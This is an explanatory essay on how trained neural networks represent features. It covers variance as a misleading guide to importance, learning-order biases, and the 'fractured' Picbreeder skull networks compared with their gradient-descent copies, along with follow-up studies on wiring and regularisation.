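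Saxe and colleagues found that when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, hidden layers lost information about it, even though their total information about the input could rise. This selective compression happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase. The result is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training made irrelevant shapes and colours harder to decode without removing them entirely.

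### Equal importance, unequal shares

A feature's share of the variance in a network's hidden states can be a poor guide to how much it matters to the network. In Network B, x₂ accounts for 25/26 of the variance, or about 96 per cent, but has no effect on the output. The share can also mislead when a network uses everything it represents. Suppose a hidden state is (3a, b), where a and b are independent and equal to 1 or −1, and the network has to output both. With readout weights of 1/3 and 1, it outputs both perfectly, but a accounts for 90 per cent of the variance and b for only 10 per cent.

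In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that training produces such imbalances. They trained a four-layer network on 32 binary inputs to give two answers, each with its own output. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The network got both right on every new input it was tested on, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Plotted along their two directions of greatest variation, the hidden states formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Someone who saw only that plot could easily conclude that the network had not learned parity.

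The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. The easy feature dominates only partly because the network learns it first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the gap between the two narrowed but did not close.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature in more than one way. As the two solutions to exclusive-or show, it can build the same answer out of different intermediate concepts, which take up variance of their own. The researchers therefore measured how much of the variance came from any pattern of the hard feature's inputs, which includes every possible intermediate step. This alone did not remove the gap, but the gap vanished when the network had also learned the hard feature first. In some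 of those cases, the hard feature's inputs accounted for slightly more of the variance.

Similar biases appeared across several architectures and training methods, though some combinations weakened or reversed them. In transformers that produced their answers in sequence, features produced earlier tended to take up more of the hidden state.

The order of training changes the hidden states of networks that behave alike, so the task doesn't fully determine those states, even though the networks use both features. This result also weakens Kantamneni and colleagues' criterion that a quantity a transformer uses should account for almost all the variation in some hidden state, since a network could depend on a quantity that accounts for very little. However, Lampinen and colleagues measured features that the networks were trained to output, so their experiment doesn't directly measure how much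 of the variation an intermediate concept will account for.

### One skull drawn in two ways

Solutions can also differ in how the network is organised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Each image came from a small network that received a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and output the pixel's colour. The site showed 15 images at a time, visitors chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm randomly changed the chosen networks to produce the next 15. These changes could include adding units and connections. Visitors had no fixed target, but one line of descent led to an image of a skull.

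Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce every pixel of the skull. The two skulls look identical. Each network receives only information about a pixel's position in the image, so the researchers could also display each hidden unit's activity across all pixels as an image.

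In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Symmetry is therefore an intermediate concept in the Picbreeder network, but the task doesn't require it, because the trained network draws the skull without forming that concept.

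Picbreeder networks can represent symmetry with a single unit. If x is the signed horizontal distance from the centre line, a unit that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 outputs about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Any later unit that receives x only through this one treats both sides the same. A network without such a unit can learn each side separately and still produce every pixel correctly.

Changing a single weight shows the difference. In the Picbreeder skull, changing certain weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink, but the image remained a skull. In a Picbreeder apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained copies, changing a weight usually broke the symmetry and distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured, because they split one concept into separate copies, and entangled, because unrelated parts of the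 image depend on the same weights.

Braun and colleagues analysed a different kind of robustness. They count any change in the output as an error, so a skull with a wider mouth would be a failure. Kumar and colleagues care whether the changed output still makes sense, so a network could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Is the orderly skull a special case?

One objection to the comparison is that Picbreeder networks are unusual. They mix several types of unit, including sine waves and bell curves, some of which make symmetry easy to express. Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained standard networks with only ReLUs, and found the same disorder. So gradient descent can produce a fractured representation without unusual units, but this result doesn't show that a standard network could have an orderly one.

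They also considered whether the trained network might be orderly along some other set of directions that individual units don't show well. They looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and at changes along random directions in the weights, and still found disorder. This makes a hidden order less likely, but they could not check every possible set of directions.

The wiring matters too. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that Picbreeder networks are unusually sparse and specialised. When they kept this wiring, randomised the other weights and trained the network by gradient descent, some of its hidden units became symmetric. The result was fragile, and Kumar and colleagues had failed to reproduce the skull image when they trained its original network, which had not yet been rearranged into layers.

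Do and colleagues also tried to find suitable wiring without copying it from Picbreeder. They trained a dense network, removed units whose activity nearly duplicated that of another unit in the same layer, retrained it, and repeated this. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining units showed clearer shapes and more symmetry. They scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change while an image-recognition model still recognised the object. Networks pruned by three standard methods all scored zero, so sparseness alone isn't enough. The score also peaked at a different network depth for each image.

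The objection is partly right, because the wiring helps explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues gave both skull networks the same layout, but many of the Picbreeder network's weights are zero, which encodes a sparse wiring that evolution had built up gradually. The trained network began with random weights on every connection. It was also trained to reproduce an image already known to have a compact, orderly solution, which may not be true of most tasks.

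Training can also produce orderly representations without evolution or hand-picked wiring. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the hidden states of the first. They then trained the first both to do its task and to make its hidden states easy for the second to reconstruct. A network trained this way drew a Picbreeder butterfly almost exactly as a network trained only on the task did, but its hidden units followed the butterfly's structure more closely.

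The method also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. When the researchers added the new pressure to runs with a penalty on large weights, the median run needed about a twelfth as many training steps to answer nearly all unseen problems correctly. That figure leaves out the work of training the second network. The result still suggests that more regular hidden states can help a network learn a general rule, and that gradient descent can find such states if the objective rewards them. Two members of the team also worked on the skull study, so this result isn't an independent test of the idea.

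Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, suggests three reasons why ordinary training so often stops at a patchwork: flexible networks can express many patchwork solutions, gradient descent tends to find them before more unified ones, and once the error is low, little pushes the network to reorganise. Network B is a small example of the third reason, since its useless weight receives no training signal. A penalty on large weights can push a network to reorganise, as it did in the networks that learned modular addition by turning dials. Freeborn adds that the task must also contain a simple rule that the network can represent.

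It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Kumar and colleagues describe how GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. It may have had separate mechanisms for adding different things, but the error alone doesn't reveal its cause. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but it could have had either a single mechanism or several that all worked. The skull experiments used small feedforward networks that each learned one image, and Kumar and colleagues accept that more data or a different architecture might reduce the problem.

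### What the task determines and what the network uses

An intermediate concept can be specific to a task even though the training targets don't include it. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, accurate networks gave synonyms nearly the same hidden states, so the task shaped that part of the representation without anyone labelling the features.

A network can use a concept that is not task-specific. For example, an exclusive-or network with a "both inputs are on" unit depends on that unit, although a network can solve the task without one.

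A task-agnostic representation can also contain a lot of information that the network doesn't use to produce its output. A probe could read x₂ perfectly from Network B, and x₂ accounts for most of the variation in its hidden states. Yet setting the second hidden unit to any other value would leave the output equal to x₁.
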